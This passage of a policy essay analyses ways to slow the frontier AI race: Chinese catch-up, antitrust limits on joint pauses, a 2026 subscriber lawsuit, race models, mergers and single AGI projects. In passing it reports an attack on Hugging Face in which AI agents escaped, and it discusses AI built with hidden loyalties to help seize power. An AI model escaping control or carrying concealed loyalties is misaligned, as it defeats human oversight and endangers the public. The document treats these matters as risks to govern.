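An American speed limit might also slow Chinese developers, even though it wouldn't bind them, because they learn so much from American developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. They train on the outputs of American models, copy techniques that have already worked, and sometimes use smuggled chips.

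If American developers made no progress for six months while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the gap between them would almost disappear. But the Chinese developers would probably slow down as they got closer, because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

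Delaying the release of finished models for longer testing would reduce the American lead even less, and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. It would also do less for safety, because American developers would keep building more capable models internally. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that it could for some months, but they don't justify a unilateral pause of several years.

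Models that anyone can download, whatever country they come from, complicate common rules. They trail the best models by only about four months, so a limit that covered only closed models might delay the general use of a dangerous capability by no more than that. Developers of open models also learn from the leaders, so limiting the leaders might make the delay longer, but it would end permanently once somebody released the weights of a model with that capability.

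*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further and argues that the United States and China aren't in a race, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing. Leads also don't last: DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first, although OpenAI hadn't explained how its own worked. On this view, when the leading country develops AI faster, it also speeds up the country behind it.

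If they are right, caution costs much less than American officials assume. In the earlier example of a $10 billion-a-year market, the winner earned $8 billion a year more than the runner-up. That lead is worth about $4.7 billion in total if the runner-up catches up after seven months, compared with $40 billion if catching up takes five years.

Arbel and Tokson note that some leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. Recursive self-improvement could also produce a lasting lead, though they think shortages of chips and electricity would limit it and let competitors catch up. This is plausible but the weakest part of their argument, since even a few months' lead could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself. Leaks are also bad for safety when the leaked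 capability is dangerous.

A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. Dossier argues that nobody could inspect Chinese developers well enough to enforce an agreement, so it would slow only the United States. O'Callahan replies that controlling AI is in the Chinese government's own interest, and that the difficulty of verification is a reason to work on it. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. Limits on chips or data centres would be closer to SALT, but would also restrict harmless uses of AI.

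Distrust may be as big an obstacle as verification. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. In a blog post translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu says he expects AI to replace him but keeps working on it because other companies would build it anyway. Like American developers, he is also driven by fear of a rival. He says he joined DeepSeek partly to keep Anthropic from controlling the most advanced AI.

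Amodei wants to slow American AI while using chip controls to preserve the American lead. The New Indian Express says this matches an outcome in the KU Leuven model where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when its chip supply is cut. The incident hotline between the United States and China could therefore help slow Chinese developers if the United States uses it to share what went wrong in cases like the attack on Hugging Face.

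## Keeping safety cooperation within antitrust law

A government can order every developer to slow down without needing their agreement. Developers that want to set limits themselves have to agree on them with their competitors, and agreements between competitors draw antitrust scrutiny because they often raise prices.

Safety cooperation can turn into a cartel without anyone planning it. Suppose two developers meet every month to test each other's unreleased models, and exchange release dates to schedule the tests. If each learns that the other will release nothing before March, neither has to hurry or cut its prices until then. The meetings may make the models safer, but customers get less for their money. A court might treat the meetings as a cartel even if the developers cared only about safety.

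### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements between competitors "per se", meaning without asking whether the agreement did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output.

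Good intentions don't make such an agreement legal. Lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients, but the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in 1990.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much. These cases are much harder for plaintiffs than per se cases, so Holland & Knight expects the legality of a pacing agreement to depend on which test a court applies.

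A joint pause could easily fail the stricter test because it is in form an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, as the legal researcher Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models, and they all resume once the danger is under control. Developers would trust this scheme only if it included firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties for cheating. But a plaintiff needs those same features to prove that an agreement exists, so including them makes the pause easier to attack in court.

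### Whether a court would count safety

Even the rule of reason might not help, because it is about competition rather than the public good in general. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

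This is a serious problem for AI developers because the best reason for a joint slowdown is the hazard externality, the harm that developers leave out of their calculations. A court that followed the engineers' case might also ignore that harm.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has suggested a way around this. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to the French technology site Clubic. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the industry's output, and a joint pause would halve that chance but reduce output by 2 percent. Expected output is 90 percent of its potential without the pause (0.9 × 100) and about 93 percent with it (0.95 × 98). The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but a judge would have to accept a forecast of catastrophe that experts dispute.

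Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a restriction can be lawful if it is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Two developers that test each other's unreleased models could probably agree not to train their own models on what they learn, because neither would hand over a model otherwise. They might also be allowed to agree to hold a model back for the two weeks that a test takes, but a six-month delay would be much harder to justify as part of the test.

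John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the developers have limited their own options by the way they describe their plans. He told Clubic that they could have presented slower releases as a consequence of working together on safety protocols. This is good advice only if that description is accurate, because calling a slowdown a testing programme won't make it ancillary if slowing down is the main purpose.

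The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. The act can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. If a project had cost 50 million subscribers $12 each, its members would pay $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. To get this limit, they have to notify the government of the project.

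However, the act doesn't protect agreements that restrict output, and it gives little protection to limits on what members research outside the project. It could therefore cover a shared safety laboratory but not a joint pause. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the act to temporary, reviewable restrictions that respond to a specific danger.

### The car makers that agreed not to do better

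Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. One of its examples is an agreement to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which comes close to describing a pacing agreement.

Article 101 also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in the market. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines count some benefits to society at large if the consumers in the market largely overlap with the people who benefit. A global catastrophe would also harm people who use AI, so developers may find it easier to make a safety argument in Europe than in the United States. But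 they would have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The EU's antitrust chief also thinks that competition between AI developers reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The Commission has already punished companies for misusing cooperation on a beneficial technology. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust. Their system injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A car with a larger tank could use more AdBlue and clean its exhaust better, but the tank takes up space and drivers dislike refilling it.

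Between 2009 and 2014, the manufacturers agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, and told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. This assured each of them that the others wouldn't clean their exhaust better than the law required, even though the technology allowed it. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million (roughly $1 billion in total). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

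This was the Commission's first cartel decision based purely on limiting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. Because the case was new, the Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful. They could standardize the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop dosing software, none of which stopped a manufacturer from building a cleaner car.

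AI developers could make the same mistake with a shared safety test. They can agree on a minimum and still compete on safety, as long as each remains free to do more. The minimum becomes a maximum if they also agree not to run further tests or advertise a safer model. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that American developers could face similar accusations if they agreed not to adopt safety measures, according to Clubic.

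A pacing agreement would have the opposite purpose, limiting technical development to reduce harm, so the car case doesn't settle whether such an agreement would be lawful. But it does show that companies can break competition law while complying with every safety standard, and that the same series of meetings can include both lawful and unlawful cooperation.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a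 subscription.

The plaintiffs say the agreement took shape mostly on 12 September, when the heads of the other three companies' AI businesses publicly endorsed the essay. They trace the coordination back to the employees' letter of July, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. They argue in the complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

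The plaintiffs may struggle to prove there was an agreement. Altman's endorsement of pacing isn't a promise to slow down, and admitting outside evaluators doesn't limit output. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour, before a case like this can go ahead.

The companies have also been talking in private. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The talks would do little to help the plaintiffs' case if they covered only technical dangers, but messages about release schedules would make it much stronger.

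The harm is also hard to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models soon after the essay, which doesn't look like a cartel restricting output. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model, but each company is free to do that on its own.

As of late September, the companies had not publicly responded to the complaint, and the court had not decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since then.

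Negotiating in public wouldn't necessarily protect developers from antitrust action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war. The FTC didn't need to show that Valassis's rival had accepted. A developer that publicly offers to delay a model if its rivals do the same takes a similar risk, though its motive may be much better.

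### American guidance since 2024

In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines for companies on cooperation between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. They argued that the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions or modern business methods, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

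The old guidelines would have helped frontier developers only modestly. They included a "safety zone" for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of the market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together would probably be well above that share. Another safety zone covered joint research if at least three independent groups outside the project could do comparable work, so two developers working together might have qualified. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

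In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance by 24 April. They didn't say whether or when they would publish any, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

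In September, Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to extend its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to AI. The existing guidance, from 2014, generally lets companies exchange technical details of an attack and ways to defend against it. Mondaq notes that the guidance is a useful model for reporting flaws in AI models, but that it doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate their release dates or the pace of their research.

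By mid-November, many of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow, although most opposed an exemption. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) describes it as guidance on how companies should control their own use of the technology.

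A developer that can't wait for general guidance can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The developer describes exactly what it plans to do, and the department states whether it intends to sue. Woodward said on 17 September that no frontier developer had even requested a meeting.

Neither guidance nor a letter prevents subscribers or state attorneys general from bringing their own cases, though the agencies' views may influence a judge. Even a developer that expects to win has to consider the cost of defending itself. A government investigation can last for years and require millions of pages of documents, according to Clubic.

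### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but said developers could start work without waiting for an exemption or a law.

Some antitrust lawyers agree with Altman. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under Joe Biden, says that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

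Amodei and Altman may both be right, about different kinds of cooperation. Developers probably don't need a waiver to compare test methods or report accidents to each other, but they would need one to agree on a cap on computing power. A waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't let them act on what they had discussed. Some developers seem to want more than Amodei's wording suggests. By October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

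David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request a pretext for building a cartel. His suspicion is reasonable even if the danger from AI is real. A joint slowdown could save the leading developers billions of dollars in training costs while their customers kept paying the same subscriptions. Companies have also used safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. A boiler-parts manufacturer used its influence in an engineering society to have a newcomer's product declared unsafe under the society's code, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

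Hanley and Rao also oppose an exemption, but they want developers to keep talking about safety. They would give the talks a proper structure now, as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. This would allow technical cooperation to continue without letting the companies decide how much competition there should be. It wouldn't produce a binding speed limit, which people who think the danger is urgent will consider a serious weakness.

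Congress could grant an exemption itself. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but it is unclear whether any of it will survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were trying in November to add limits on chip exports to the bill.

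A law that requires developers to stop at a certain capability would be better than an antitrust exemption that allows them to. Felstead points out that companies obeying a legal duty aren't conspiring with each other, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Legislators would also decide how much progress to give up, instead of leaving that to companies that might profit from the delay. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill would make a limit easier to enforce later, but it wouldn't protect developers from antitrust liability if they agreed to pause together.

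If Congress does grant an exemption, the exemption should name the specific danger that justifies a restriction and set an expiry date. It should not cover prices or customers, and it should require a government official to attend the developers' meetings. These conditions would make collusion harder to hide, though still possible.

### Joint acts, from low to high risk

The table grades some things that developers might do together by their legal risk in the United States. The grades are estimates because they rely mostly on cases from other industries.

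| Joint act | Legal risk | Safeguards that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of accidents, attacks and flaws | Low | Share technical facts and leave out prices, customers and product plans |
| Doing safety research together | Low | Notify the government, and leave members free to do other research |
| Testing each other's released models | Low | Publish the methods and results |
| Setting a common safety test | Low to moderate | Let newcomers take part, and let everyone exceed the minimum |
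| Pooling computing power for safety tests | Moderate | Have an independent operator run it, so that members don't see each other's plans |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Moderate | Use outside testers, or staff who can't pass information to product teams |
| Letting a shared auditor trigger pauses | High | Use separate contracts and published criteria, and ask for a business review letter first |
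| Agreeing to pause or to cap computing power | Very high | Get a law or an exemption first |
| Agreeing release dates | Very high | Decide them separately unless a law sets them |

A report about the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, could safely explain how the agents escaped and which warning signs OpenAI missed. It shouldn't mention when OpenAI planned to release the model or how much it would charge. In 2015, Congress created an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks, and Felstead thinks it might cover some AI research too. The exemption was originally temporary, so a developer should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

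OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Felstead suspects that they avoided unreleased ones partly because they feared regulators. But joint testing would be most useful on unreleased models, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An outside evaluator could test these models for several developers and tell each one only about dangers that affect its own models. The evaluator would have to keep release dates and capability scores confidential.

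A shared auditor with the power to trigger pauses is harder to defend. Even if each developer signed its own contract with the auditor and promised the others nothing, Felstead notes that one developer's failed test would still stop another's work, much as a direct agreement would. The antitrust risk would be lower if the auditor published a warning and each developer decided for itself what to do. But the scheme would also be weaker, because a developer that feared losing its lead could ignore the warning.

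Developers that want a binding pause can still ask legislators for one together. The Supreme Court has long protected competitors that jointly lobby for a law, even if the law would restrict competition. The developers can propose the capability threshold, the length of the pause and the penalty for breaking it, as long as they don't enforce the rules among themselves before the legislature has voted.

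## Reducing the number of developers

A lone developer has no competitor to fear or collude with. Governments could reduce the number of developers by allowing mergers, combining development into one national or international project, or banning the activity that developers are racing to complete. These are the strongest responses to a race and would be hard to reverse.

### Why more firms move faster

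Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of coming first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. (Adding developers also speeds up the race in Gan's baseline.)

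A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. The firm that builds AGI safely earns $300 billion, and a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, whoever causes it. The chance that a firm's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that it spends on speed. AGI would take one year on average if the whole industry spent everything on speed, and two years if it spent half. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year, and each chooses the share that is best for it given the others' choices.

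| Equal firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Each firm's expected result when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7.7 years | +$235 billion |
| 2 | 25% | 4.0 years | +$63 billion |
| 3 | 29% | 3.5 years | +$13 billion |
| 4 | 31% | 3.2 years | −$10 billion |
| 5 | 32% | 3.1 years | −$23 billion |

With four or more firms, each expects AGI to leave it worse off than if nobody built it, yet they all keep racing. A firm that dropped out of the four-firm race would give up its chance of the $300 billion and still face roughly a 31 percent chance of losing $200 billion. Its expected loss would rise from $10 billion to about $62 billion. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

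Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which the expected result turns negative the critical market size. In the simplified version, it is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss, or 3.5 firms here. If a catastrophe cost each firm only $100 billion, it would be five. Above the critical size, every firm would gain from a rule that stopped them all, so a chief executive who is spending billions on the race can still sincerely ask for regulation.

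The table also suggests that going from four developers to three achieves little. Most of the benefit comes from going from two to one, which leaves no competition.

### More money, a promise or a public developer

Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it reduces the danger when the number of firms is below the critical size and increases it when the number is above. In the example, doubling each firm's resources lowers the chance of catastrophe from 13 to 10 percent with one firm and from 24.7 to 24.0 percent with two. With five firms it rises slightly, from 32.0 to 32.2 percent.

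When firms expect to benefit from AGI, they hurry partly because they are impatient. Extra resources shorten the wait anyway, so firms can devote a larger share to safety. When firms expect AGI to hurt them, they want to delay it, but with extra resources, holding back delays it less, so they have less reason to hold back. A cap on chips could therefore make a small industry, where firms still expect to benefit, more dangerous and a crowded one safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

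A credible promise by one firm can also help. Suppose one of the three firms in the table commits to spending 25 percent of its resources on speed instead of 29. The other two slow down slightly, and all three end up better off. If it commits to 10 percent, its rivals drop to 26 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 24 percent. But the cautious firm wins so rarely that it does worse than before, so a company answerable to shareholders probably wouldn't go that far.

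A public developer could put safety first because it doesn't need the prize. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that did so could also encourage private competitors to be more careful. In the example, this depends on whether the public developer replaces a private one. If it joins as a fourth developer, the three private firms spend slightly more on speed (29.2 percent instead of 28.9). The overall risk still falls, to 27 percent, because the public developer sometimes wins.

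A public developer that is far behind will never win, and staying close to the leading developers is expensive. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing power in one month of the third quarter. The public developer also has to remain cautious when its government is worried about China.

### Which mergers would help

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so its safety level is only 0.2. If the top two merge, the lead grows to 0.5 and the safety level rises to 1, which means the merged company can take full precautions. If the second and third merge instead, the lead stays the same or shrinks.

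American law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so a competition authority is most likely to block the merger that would do most for safety. Shared ownership, such as Google's stake in Anthropic, is a milder alternative. A company that owns a tenth of its rival loses a little less when the rival wins, which lowers enmity. However, such stakes can also weaken price competition.

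A merged company would still ignore harm to outsiders, so it might stop too late for them even if it stopped earlier than rivals would, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The number of serious competitors may stay small without government intervention. The model in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) implies that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race. This is consistent with the small number of developers at the frontier, but even that number may already be above the critical size.

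### Who would control a single project

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI's later essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way of aligning OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome.

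The trigger works badly when several developers are close. If three rivals each have an independent 30 percent chance of succeeding within two years, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will, even though no single rival has a better-than-even chance. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious. The principles it published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

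In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal for a national project. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Despite its name, the program could leave several developers in place and give each of them more money. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, that increases the danger if the industry is above its critical size.

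CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954, is a common model for an international AI project. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, have one vote each and publish their results. Publication suits particle physics but could spread dangerous AI capabilities. Membership also doesn't stop a state from funding a rival laboratory.

Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, was closer to a business. Countries invested roughly in proportion to their use of the satellites, and larger investors had more votes. Members had to consult each other before setting up a competing international system, but could go ahead even if others objected. In 1984 the United States approved private competitors. Forethought, a research organisation, studies this model in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it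 describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. Another of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty.

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter design, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work but would not restrict narrower AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately left out how governments would come to agree to this.

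A single developer could also be a company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that one or more corporations develop AGI, with shareholders in many countries, stronger corporate governance and rules set by a government. In one version, a single listed American "AGI Corp" sells shares to people around the world. A reply to the paper objects that this would reward the founders and early investors who helped create the danger.

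| Design | Who controls it | Who may leave | How it keeps rivals out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | The project that OpenAI assists | Depends on the agreement | It removes only OpenAI |
| 2024 US proposal | The US government and its contractors | Companies that decline new contracts | It doesn't |
| CERN-like body | States, with equal votes | Any member | It doesn't |
| Intelsat-like body | States, with votes weighted by investment | Any member | Members consult before competing |
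| MAGIC | Member states | A state that gives up membership and the ban | Members ban other advanced AI |
| Bostrom's AGI Corp | Shareholders, under government rules | Any shareholder, by selling | Depends on the host government |

Only MAGIC clearly ends the race, and only if every capable state joins. A state that left would have the strongest reason to race, because the others would have spent years not competing with it.

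### Concentrated power

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) consider merging Western AGI development into a single project, probably with heavy American government involvement. They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western developers and leave fewer places for spies to attack, but also to concentrate power. Forethought's summary of the note calls the overall effect very unclear and gives a tentative guess that centralizing would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

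*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could do much of the work of the soldiers and officials whose obedience people have always needed to seize power. Those who control the AI could make it loyal to themselves rather than to the law. They could also hide such loyalty inside systems that the army or government later relied on, or keep the best hacking and planning abilities to themselves. If several developers have equally good AI, one can examine another's models for hidden loyalties or help a government resist, whereas if there is only one project, nobody outside it has comparable tools.

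Competing developers also have a reason to sell access to their best models. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's note doubted that five similar projects would all hold back their strongest systems, since any of them could profit by selling access. A monopoly could sell weaker models at a high price and use the strongest ones to extend its lead. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but extreme outcome of such concentration, in which AGI's owners dominate the world economy and democratic institutions break down.

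Supporters of a single project can reply that a winner-takes-all race might also end in a monopoly, and that elected governments have more experience of dividing power than companies do. Davidson and colleagues' safeguards would help in either case. They include independent audits for hidden loyalties, rules on what the AI may do for its developer's leaders, and access for several branches of government.

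A single project could reduce one danger while increasing the other. Suppose a lasting seizure of power would be 60 percent as bad as a catastrophe, and the project lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. It does more harm than good if it raises the chance of a seizure by more than 8.3 points (5 / 0.6). Nobody can measure either change in risk well, so Forethought's advice to improve whichever arrangement comes about is sensible, but it doesn't help a legislature that has to choose one.

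### A shared mistake

Another reply to the note treats each AGI project as a draw from an urn that contains some dangerous systems, so fewer projects mean fewer draws. If five projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of building a system with a hidden, dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project.

But the chance that all five systems are flawed is about one in three million. A single project is safer if one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but several projects may be safer if sound systems can expose or contain a flawed one. A single project's mistakes also spread further, because every hospital, bank and army that uses its AI gets the same flaw.

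AI developers copy each other's methods, so five of them offer less protection than they would if their mistakes were independent. A single project could provide some of that protection by giving a separate team full access to its models and the authority to stop their release. The team would need its own budget and leadership, or it might share the blind spots of the project's developers.

Readers of the note also disagreed about whether centralizing would speed up progress. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research. A single project that pooled the chips of three equal developers would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as each was alone, before counting any loss from bureaucracy or from dropping the other developers' ideas.

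### Rival methods inside one project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several methods of producing the material for them at once. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium containing far more of the isotope uranium-235 than the 0.7 percent found in nature. In May 1942 nobody knew which method would work in time, so the scientists in charge recommended developing five. They dropped centrifuges later that year and kept heavy-water reactors only as a minor backup. In 1944 the project added thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing separately.

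| Route | Approximate cost | What it yielded by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Uranium enriched to about 0.9 percent, as feed for other plants |
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium, also as feed |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | The highly enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb |
| Graphite reactors | $390 million | The plutonium in the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |
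| Centrifuges | Dropped in 1942 | Nothing |

None of the three uranium plants could produce enough bomb material on its own in time. Their managers used the competing methods in sequence, feeding the output of the diffusion plants into the electromagnetic one. If the government had backed only the most promising method, it might have had no uranium bomb in 1945.

In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned. A small group had been working since 1943 on a different design, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium, and the laboratory quickly reorganized around it. In a race between companies, a group with such an unpromising idea might have lost its funding.

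The project still made the mistake of dropping centrifuges, and outside competitors later corrected it. Centrifuges eventually became the world's main way of enriching uranium because they use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. When a single project drops an approach, that approach may disappear unless someone outside is free to continue it.

A single AI project could copy the arrangement by giving teams separate budgets and different methods, and by letting outsiders review any decision to close a team. As with independent developers, this widens the search only if the teams don't all depend on the same assumption. Rewarding the teams for a joint result would also give them less reason than competing companies have to hide problems from each other.

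### Provoking another race

A national project removes competitors at home, but foreign governments may see it as a threat. Hadshar and Davidson note that such a project could reduce racing by widening the American lead, or increase racing by prompting China to speed up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

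Suppose a national project would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent if China didn't respond, but raise it to 30 percent if China started an all-out project of its own. The project reduces the danger only if China is less than 50 percent likely to respond that way. A government that announces its project as a way to win the race makes that response more likely.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy, limit public debate and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy may also fail to keep the technology from rivals. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the plutonium bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy.

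The Manhattan Project also outlasted the race that justified it. Its scientists had feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was far from having one. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, and almost everyone else stayed. A single AI project would need a rule written in advance for when to slow down or stop.

### Banning the activity

A ban avoids both the race and the problem of choosing who controls the winner. According to figures that an AI agent collected for *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". But a ban also makes secret work more valuable, because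 a violator would have no open competitors.

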